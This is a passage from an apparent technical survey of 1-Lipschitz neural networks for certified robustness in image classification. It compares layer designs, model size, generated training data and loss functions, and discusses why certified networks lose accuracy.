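The networks in the main table differ in architecture, loss function and training time as well as in their layers. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (2024), by Bernd Prach, Fabio Brau and colleagues, addresses this with a systematic comparison of memory use, speed and certified robust accuracy. Brau and colleagues cite it as evidence that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves performance. They decline to name a best layer overall, because the choice depends on the available memory and computing time, the architecture and the target radius.

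Results from the BRONet team, reproduced by Hu and colleagues, also suggest that the type of layer matters less than the main table implies. The team trained networks of 59 to 83 million parameters on CIFAR-10 with generated data, using seven methods that included SLL, several kinds of orthogonal layer and LiResNet's norm regularisation. CRA at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. SLL reached 76.8%, 1.5 points below BRONet's layer, while the separately published SLL and BRONet networks, trained without generated data, differ by 5.8 points.

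Hu and colleagues found a much larger difference in an earlier experiment for the LiResNet paper. Their 12-block architecture reached a CRA of 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on CIFAR-100 with SLL layers, compared with 66.9% and 38.3% with their own layers. They concluded that SLL's published scores are due more to its 236 million parameters, many of them in wide dense layers, than to how it bounds the residual block. The BRONet team's later result makes this less certain, since SLL did nearly as well as the other layers in a network of 83 million parameters. Generated data may have helped SLL more than the others, or the training settings in the earlier experiment may have suited SLL badly.

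A third experiment shows how much a loose bound on a residual block can cost. Hu and colleagues trained three architectures with the same loss and 256 channels. The ConvNet had no skip paths, and the ResNet had ordinary residual blocks bounded with the triangle inequality. The table gives CRA at 36/255:

| Dataset | Blocks | ConvNet | ResNet | LiResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
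| | 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
| | 18 | Did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| | 12 | 35.0 | 33.5 | 37.8 |
| | 18 | Did not converge | 33.6 | 38.0 |

With six blocks, adding ordinary skip paths lowered CRA by 3.7 points on CIFAR-10. Skip paths made the deepest network trainable, but the extra depth brought almost no gain. This is consistent with the benefit Brau and colleagues report for CPL and SLL, because those layers have a Lipschitz bound of 1 despite their skip paths. Skip paths seem to help certified accuracy when the bound accounts for how they combine with the branch. The LiResNet comparison alone does not prove this, since the ResNet also has non-linear branches and LiResNet does not.

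The loss function had a smaller effect. LiResNet introduced EMMA, a loss that requires a margin over every wrong class at once instead of only the closest one. With earlier losses, the closest wrong class often changed from one epoch to the next. Early in training, this happened for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10. Replacing an older loss with EMMA raised LiResNet's CRA by 0.1 points on CIFAR-10, 0.5 on CIFAR-100 and 1.5 on Tiny-ImageNet.

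### Larger networks

More parameters usually help, but the gains are small relative to the extra computation. Going from 5 to 49 million parameters raised LiResNet's CRA at 36/255 by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.0 on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on Tiny-ImageNet. Differences in design matter more than differences in size. On CIFAR-10, the 5-million-parameter LiResNet matched the 64.4% CRA of the 236-million-parameter CPL network, with slightly higher clean accuracy. On Tiny-ImageNet, the sandwich network beat an SLL network 28 times its size.

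When Hu and colleagues enlarged LipNeXt without extra data, clean accuracy kept rising but CRA began to fall. On CIFAR-10, going from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy by 3.5 points and CRA at a radius of 36/255 by 2.0, but lowered CRA by 0.4 points at 72/255 and by 2.6 at 108/255. The same increase raised every score on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. Hu and colleagues attribute the fall in CRA to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes more robust on its training images but less robust on new ones.

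On ImageNet, which has far more training images, CRA was still rising at two billion parameters. Enlarging LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points and CRA at radius 36/255 by 0.9 points. Hu and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes on 400 of the ImageNet classes and measured CRA at radius 1. With 32 blocks, increasing the width from 1,024 to 4,096 channels multiplied the number of parameters by about 16 and raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%.

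Hu and colleagues' evidence on depth is weaker. With 2,048 channels, CRA rose from 22.4% at 8 blocks to 26.9% at 64, then barely changed at 128. They also compared five networks with a billion parameters each and concluded that 32 blocks is the best depth, but the CRA of these five ranged only from 28.6% to 30.0%. The network with 128 blocks and 2,048 channels appears in both comparisons, with a CRA of 26.8% in the first and 28.9% in the second. This unexplained difference of 2.1 points is larger than the range among the five networks, so the results do not establish that 32 blocks is best.

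### Generated training data

In the LiResNet paper, Hu and colleagues added images generated by diffusion models to the training data. The generators were trained only on each dataset's own training images, so they added no outside photographs and no information about the test set. The generated images raised certified robust accuracy (CRA) at a radius of 36/255 by 3.2 percentage points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by 3.0 on Tiny-ImageNet. Each gain was larger than the one from increasing the number of parameters tenfold.

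Later networks gained more. These are the changes, in percentage points, for networks of the same size with and without generated data:

| Network and dataset | Clean | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet, CIFAR-10 | +5.6 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +12.0 |
| LipNeXt 256M, CIFAR-10 | +3.2 | +6.0 | +9.2 | +11.6 |
| BRONet, CIFAR-100 | +7.3 | +8.9 | +8.6 | +6.9 |
| LipNeXt 256M, CIFAR-100 | +4.7 | +7.1 | +6.6 | +5.3 |

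On CIFAR-10, the gain from generated data grows with the radius. Generated data also changes the effect of model size. When LipNeXt was enlarged from 256 to 512 million parameters with this data, its clean accuracy and its CRA at all three radii rose on both datasets. The gains at the two larger radii were less than one point, so the extra parameters still mainly improved clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

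The LiResNet experiments on ImageNet did not use generated data, because earlier work on adversarial training had found diminishing returns on that dataset. BRONet later gained 3.0 points of clean accuracy and 3.1 points of CRA by using generated data on ImageNet. The published ImageNet results for LipNeXt do not use it, so adding it may improve LipNeXt's scores.

Further gains in robust accuracy require much more data or computation. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prach and Lampert, who found that each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set adds about 5% to certified robust accuracy. At that rate, a tenfold increase would add about 17%. Adversarial training of the network with the 74% empirical record used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network's developers estimated that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations,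 roughly a billion times as many.

### No image results for the LDLᵀ networks

Juston and colleagues report no results for LDLT-L or LDLT-R on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet. They say the convolutional version takes too much computation, and they leave these tests to future work. It works with complex numbers, and representing these as blocks of real numbers doubles the size of the matrices. Image datasets also need many channels, which makes every factorisation larger.

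The tabular results are a poor guide to how the LDLᵀ networks would perform on images. Sandwich layers clearly beat SLL on tabular data, but on CIFAR-100 the sandwich network has a CRA at 36/255 1.4 points lower than an SLL network nine times its size. Testing LDLT-R on images would also require the corrected formula for B.

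## Why certified networks lose accuracy

Researchers have blamed the lower accuracy of certified networks on the training loss, limits on what these networks can compute, loose Lipschitz bounds and too little training data. Some have also argued that no method could avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness.

### The constraint alone costs no clean accuracy

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021), in *Pay attention to your loss*, argue that 1-Lipschitz networks can classify as accurately as any others. If a network g has Lipschitz constant L, then g/L is 1-Lipschitz and makes the same predictions, because dividing every score by the same positive number doesn't change which score is highest. The argument also works layer by layer for feed-forward ReLU networks. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, and rescaling the biases to match, only scales all the scores by a common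 positive factor.

In one test, a 1-Lipschitz network learned random labels for CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy, so the constraint did not stop it from fitting arbitrary labels. A small 1-Lipschitz network without skip paths, batch normalisation or dropout reached 88.2% validation accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Scaling down a network's scores to reduce its Lipschitz constant L does not make it certifiable, because the margins shrink by the same factor. Ordinary training does little to increase the margins relative to L. Once a network classifies all its training images correctly, training can keep lowering the cross-entropy loss by scaling up the scores. Béthune and colleagues prove that the loss can approach zero only if L grows without limit. In their MNIST experiment, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 epochs while validation accuracy stayed around 99%. The scores of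 a 1-Lipschitz network cannot be scaled up in this way, so the loss determines which images get large margins.

### How the loss sets the trade-off

A two-class network can use a single score f that is positive for one class and negative for the other. If f is 1-Lipschitz, the certified radius at an input x is |f(x)|. If x has label y = ±1, the cross-entropy loss is log(1 + exp(−τ y f(x))), where the scale τ is normally 1.

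Suppose that 90% of the data lie at one point with label 1, and the other 10% lie at a second point, 0.4 away, with label −1. A score of 0.2 at the first point and −0.2 at the second would classify everything correctly, with a radius of 0.2 at both points. Minimising the loss over all 1-Lipschitz scores gives different results:

| τ | Score at first point | Score at second point | Clean accuracy |
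|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 1.84 | 90% |
| 5 | 0.51 | 0.11 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.33 | −0.07 | 100% |
| 100 | 0.21 | −0.19 | 100% |

With the default τ = 1, the best score misclassifies the smaller class, although a perfect 1-Lipschitz classifier exists. Raising τ above about 7.1 corrects this but reduces the radius at the first point. Béthune and colleagues show the same effect with overlapping clusters. They also show that as τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified radius, counting the radii of misclassified inputs as negative. A classifier trained this way can be wrong almost half the time even when the two classes do not overlap.

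Losses for certified networks ask for a specific margin. Let M be the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. Certifying a correct prediction at radius ε requires M to exceed √2 L ε, so a hinge loss penalises only the amount by which M falls short of this. The loss used with AOL is smoother. It subtracts an offset m from the correct score, divides all scores by a temperature t, computes the cross-entropy and multiplies the result by t. With two classes this gives

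t log(1 + exp((m − M)/t)).

The temperature t acts as the inverse of τ. Brau and colleagues report that a higher temperature improves CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

At L = 1 and ε = 36/255, an image needs a margin of about 0.2 to be certified. Plain cross-entropy (m = 0, t = 1) still pushes an image with margin M = 0.6 towards a larger margin, at 35% of the maximum strength. With m = 0.2 and t = 0.05, the push falls to 0.03% of the maximum, so training concentrates on images that lack a certificate.

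GloRo instead adds an extra class that stands for "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus √2 L ε. If √2 L ε is 0.2 and the two ordinary scores are 0.5 and 0.2, the extra class scores 0.4 and the prediction is certified. If the ordinary scores are 0.5 and 0.4, the extra class scores 0.6, which is the highest, and the prediction is not certified. Training with ordinary cross-entropy on all the classes therefore pushes the correct class's score above the extra class's score as well.

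EMMA gives each class its own offset, which depends on the current image. The LiResNet paper describes it as targeting every wrong class, while Brau and colleagues describe it as targeting only the runner-up. The two descriptions agree when there are only two classes. BRONet's logit-annealing loss puts less weight on images whose margins are already large.

The choice of loss can greatly change both clean accuracy and CRA. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, trained one architecture to either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% CRA on CIFAR-10 by changing only the loss. Béthune and colleagues tried three families of loss on the same dataset and found that adjusting the parameters of each traded clean accuracy for robust accuracy. The loss therefore explains much of the drop in clean accuracy, but not why no setting achieves both high clean accuracy and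 high robust accuracy. Even the EMMA loss raised LiResNet's CRA only slightly.

### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

For large certified radii, the score has to rise as steeply as the Lipschitz bound allows between the decision boundary and each image. This is hard to achieve with stacks of norm-constrained linear layers and ReLUs. For example, a network can send x to two ReLUs with weights (1, −1)/√2 and add their outputs with weights (1, 1)/√2. Both weight matrices have norm 1. For positive x, the second ReLU outputs zero, which shrinks any small change by a factor of √2. The output layer shrinks it by √2 again, so the network computes |x|/2, with half the slope the bound allows.

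Brau and colleagues cite a 2019 result by Anil, Lucas and Grosse that norm-constrained ReLU stacks cannot compute |x| without losing gradient norm. To preserve gradient norm at every input, such a network could pass changes only through ReLUs that are always on, which would make the function linear. MaxMin avoids this loss because it sorts each pair of values and keeps both. It turns (x, −x)/√2 into (|x|, −|x|)/√2, and output weights of (1, −1)/√2 then give |x| exactly.

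Anil and colleagues also proved that GroupSort networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with a single output. The theorem applies to networks that limit the rows of each weight matrix instead of its spectral norm, so it does not directly cover the orthogonal layers that researchers use in practice. Béthune and colleagues rely on this theorem, but their experiments use orthogonal layers.

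Skip paths give ReLU networks the same power. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb prove this in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* for networks with a linear layer with biases, a stack of CPL-type blocks and a final projection onto a vector of length 1. 1-Lipschitz networks of this form can approximate any single-output 1-Lipschitz function to any accuracy on any closed and bounded set of inputs. The proof uses a block's ability to sort two numbers. With the single weight row W = (−1, 1)/√2, the block x − 2Wᵀ ReLU(Wx) outputs the larger of x_1 and x_2, then the smaller. Combining maxima and minima of linear functions produces every piecewise linear function, and these can approximate the other 1-Lipschitz functions.

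The theorem lets width and depth grow without limit. It requires the whole network to be 1-Lipschitz but does not separately limit the norm of the first layer. Existing implementations limit that norm to 1, and the theorem does not show that they can still approximate the same functions. A second theorem covers networks with a fixed width of d + 3 for d inputs and an explicit limit on every layer. These networks need extra linear maps between the blocks, and such a map can increase Euclidean distances on its own. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent would find the approximating network.

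The paper proves less about networks with many outputs, such as classifiers. Its networks can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with several outputs, but the approximating networks may not be 1-Lipschitz themselves. Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown.

The single-output theorem is enough to guarantee a certified radius of at least about half the true distance to the decision boundary. Each class can have its own network, trained to output the distance from x to the edge of that class's region, or zero if x is outside it. Each distance is a 1-Lipschitz function, so the theorem applies. The margin at x is then the true distance to the decision boundary, apart from approximation error. The difference between two 1-Lipschitz scores has a Lipschitz constant of at most 2, so the certified radius is at least half the margin.

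Experiments also suggest that current networks are expressive enough for current datasets. Prach and Lampert trained a CPL convolutional network and a fully connected AOL network on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, with a large offset and no data augmentation. The AOL network had almost perfect CRA on the training images, even at radius 1, but much lower CRA on the test images. They note that much larger training sets could require larger networks.

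### How much loose bounds cost

If the proven bound L is twice the true Lipschitz constant, every certified radius is half as large as it could be. The loss then requires twice the necessary margin. Meeting this requirement can flatten the network's scores and make it misclassify difficult images, so using a loose bound in training can lower clean accuracy as well as CRA.

Layers that are each 1-Lipschitz can have the same problem. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* points out that a stack of them can shrink distances too much. This may be why orthogonal and AOL networks fell well short of the permitted slope in Wang and Manchester's square-wave test.

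The same paper gives a tighter bound, LipLT, that is fast enough to use in training. Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, the block Ax + B ReLU(Cx) equals (A + BC/2)x + B|Cx|/2, and its Lipschitz constant is at most

‖A + BC/2‖ + ‖B‖‖C‖/2.

This bound gives 1 for x − ReLU(x) and 2 for x + ReLU(x), both exact. It is never worse than the triangle inequality, because it lets the linear part of the branch cancel the skip path. It is less accurate than LipSDP but works for much larger networks.

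A local bound only has to hold near one image. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compute a range for every neuron's input over all perturbations within the radius. A ReLU whose input range is entirely negative always outputs zero, so they delete its row and column from the neighbouring weight matrices before computing the norms. For example, deleting the first neuron of a layer with weights diag(3, 1) lowers the norm from 3 to 1. They also cap each ReLU at a trainable maximum so that more neurons have constant outputs.

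On CIFAR-10, a network with six convolutional and two dense layers had 65.7% clean accuracy and 51.3% CRA at 36/255 when trained with BCP, an earlier method. Applying the local bound after training raised CRA only to 51.8%, while using it during training raised CRA to 54.3% and clean accuracy to 70.7%. The tighter bound therefore helped mainly by changing what the network learned.

The results also limit how much of the total loss a better bound could recover. The best version, which used MaxMin, had 77.4% clean accuracy, 70.4% accuracy under attack and 60.7% CRA. An ordinary network with the same number of layers had 87.5% clean accuracy. The difference of 26.8 points between 87.5% and 60.7% breaks down as follows:

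| Part of the difference | Points |
|---|---|
| Lower clean accuracy | 10.1 |
| Images that the attack caused the network to misclassify | 7.0 |
| Images that survived the attack but had no certificate | 9.7 |

For this trained network, a perfect bound could certify at most another 9.7% of the test images, and fewer if the attack missed some perturbations. Training with a better bound might also recover some clean accuracy, as it did for the ReLU network.

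Certified accuracy can fall far below accuracy under attack. In one failed run, Huang and colleagues started power iteration from random vectors and ran only two steps per update, which gave inaccurate norms during training. The network still had 69.0% accuracy under attack, but they could certify only 0.5% of the test images.

### How much data robust learning needs

Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs on smaller subsets to keep total computation constant. CRA rose by about 5% with each doubling of the training data. More computation on the same data helped much less. Fully connected and convolutional networks performed similarly after long training, which suggests that architecture mattered less than the amount of data.

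On all three datasets, CRA followed an S-shaped curve as the number of images grew. It was almost flat for small amounts of CIFAR-100 data, rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of images, and levelled off on MNIST as it approached 100%. If CIFAR-10 stayed on the linear part at 5 percentage points per doubling, going from 61.7% to 95% would take about seven doublings, or 6.4 million images. It would probably take more, because the curve has to flatten near the top.

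They also prove that robust learning can need far more data than ordinary learning. In their construction, all but one of the features are random and equal 1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last feature is tiny, and its sign always gives the label. An ordinary classifier can use this feature to be right every time, but a small perturbation can erase it, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. With 22 random features there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can then reach 51% robust accuracy on average over all possible rules, even though a perfect robust classifier exists for each one.

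CIFAR-10 partly resembles this construction. Prach and Lampert ordered the directions in pixel space by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the 512 directions with the most variation, only about 2% of the variance remained, but an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The 16 directions with the most variation contain 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network using only these reached 43% test accuracy. When they combined those 16 directions with the ones left after removing the first 512, ordinary test accuracy was 86% and robust test accuracy was 35%.

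An ordinary network reached 39% accuracy with the last 1,024 directions, which contain 0.02% of the variance. If pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25, two images typically differ by about 0.28 in these directions. Two images that far apart with different labels cannot both have radii above 0.14, so the signal is almost useless at 36/255. This argument is weaker for the larger set of directions with 2% of the variance. Images there typically differ by about 2.8, so distance alone does not rule out a robust classifier, although the differences that distinguish the classes may be much smaller than that.

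The large gap between training and test CRA in Prach and Lampert's experiment is a clear case of overfitting. Béthune and colleagues claim that, with a suitable margin, a 1-Lipschitz network can be as large as we like without risk of overfitting. They base this on the VC dimension, which measures how many examples a family of classifiers can label in every possible way. But for images with 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 and a margin of 1, that dimension is greater than 10^2,000, so it guarantees nothing for a training set of 50,000 images.

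### Whether accuracy and robustness conflict

In the two-point example, the points are only 0.4 apart, so no classifier can be correct at both with radii above 0.2. Similarly, accuracy and robustness would inherently conflict in image classification only if images of different classes were very close together or the correct label were uncertain.

Tsipras and colleagues gave a theoretical example of the conflict between accuracy and robustness in 2019. In their example, one strong feature matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features are each slightly correlated with the correct label. Averaging the weak features gives almost perfect accuracy, but an attacker who can change every feature slightly can make all the weak features correlate with the wrong label instead.

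A classifier with 99% accuracy has to follow the weak features in at least 80% of the cases where the strong feature is wrong. After the attack, inputs whose strong feature is correct look exactly like those cases, so the classifier gets at least 80% of them wrong. Its robust accuracy is at most 19%.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, reached the opposite conclusion for real images. They found that images of different classes in standard datasets are too far apart for the usual perturbations to close the gap, so a classifier can in principle be both accurate and robust. They call the trade-off "not intrinsic". They measured only the images in the datasets, and they acknowledge that closer pairs may exist but be too rare to appear in the test sets.

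Prach and Lampert overfitted an AOL network to CIFAR-10 and certified almost all the training images at a Euclidean radius of 1. This is independent evidence that images of different classes are far enough apart in Euclidean distance to be certified at 36/255. If two images of different classes are both correctly classified and certified at radius 1, they must be at least 2 apart, since otherwise the point halfway between them would need two different predictions. Certifying both at 36/255 only requires a distance of 0.28. Prach and Lampert also point out that people are usually both accurate and robust on such tasks, although people also supply the labels that define a correct answer.

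*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that uncertain labels put an upper bound on certified accuracy. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which is above zero when the same input can have different labels. Requiring the prediction to stay the same throughout a neighbourhood around each input adds errors wherever the neighbourhood contains inputs from another class. On the synthetic Moons dataset, certified accuracy settled below the calculated bound as the sample grew.

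The paper measures a perturbation by the largest change to any single input value, which it limits to 2/255 for CIFAR-10. A perturbation within that limit can have a Euclidean length of up to 0.43, about three times 36/255, so a ceiling calculated for these perturbations does not apply directly to the usual Euclidean certificates. The distances between CIFAR-10 training images suggest that the ceiling at a Euclidean radius of 36/255 is far above the current best CRA of about 82%, but the ceiling must fall at radii large enough to reach images of other classes.
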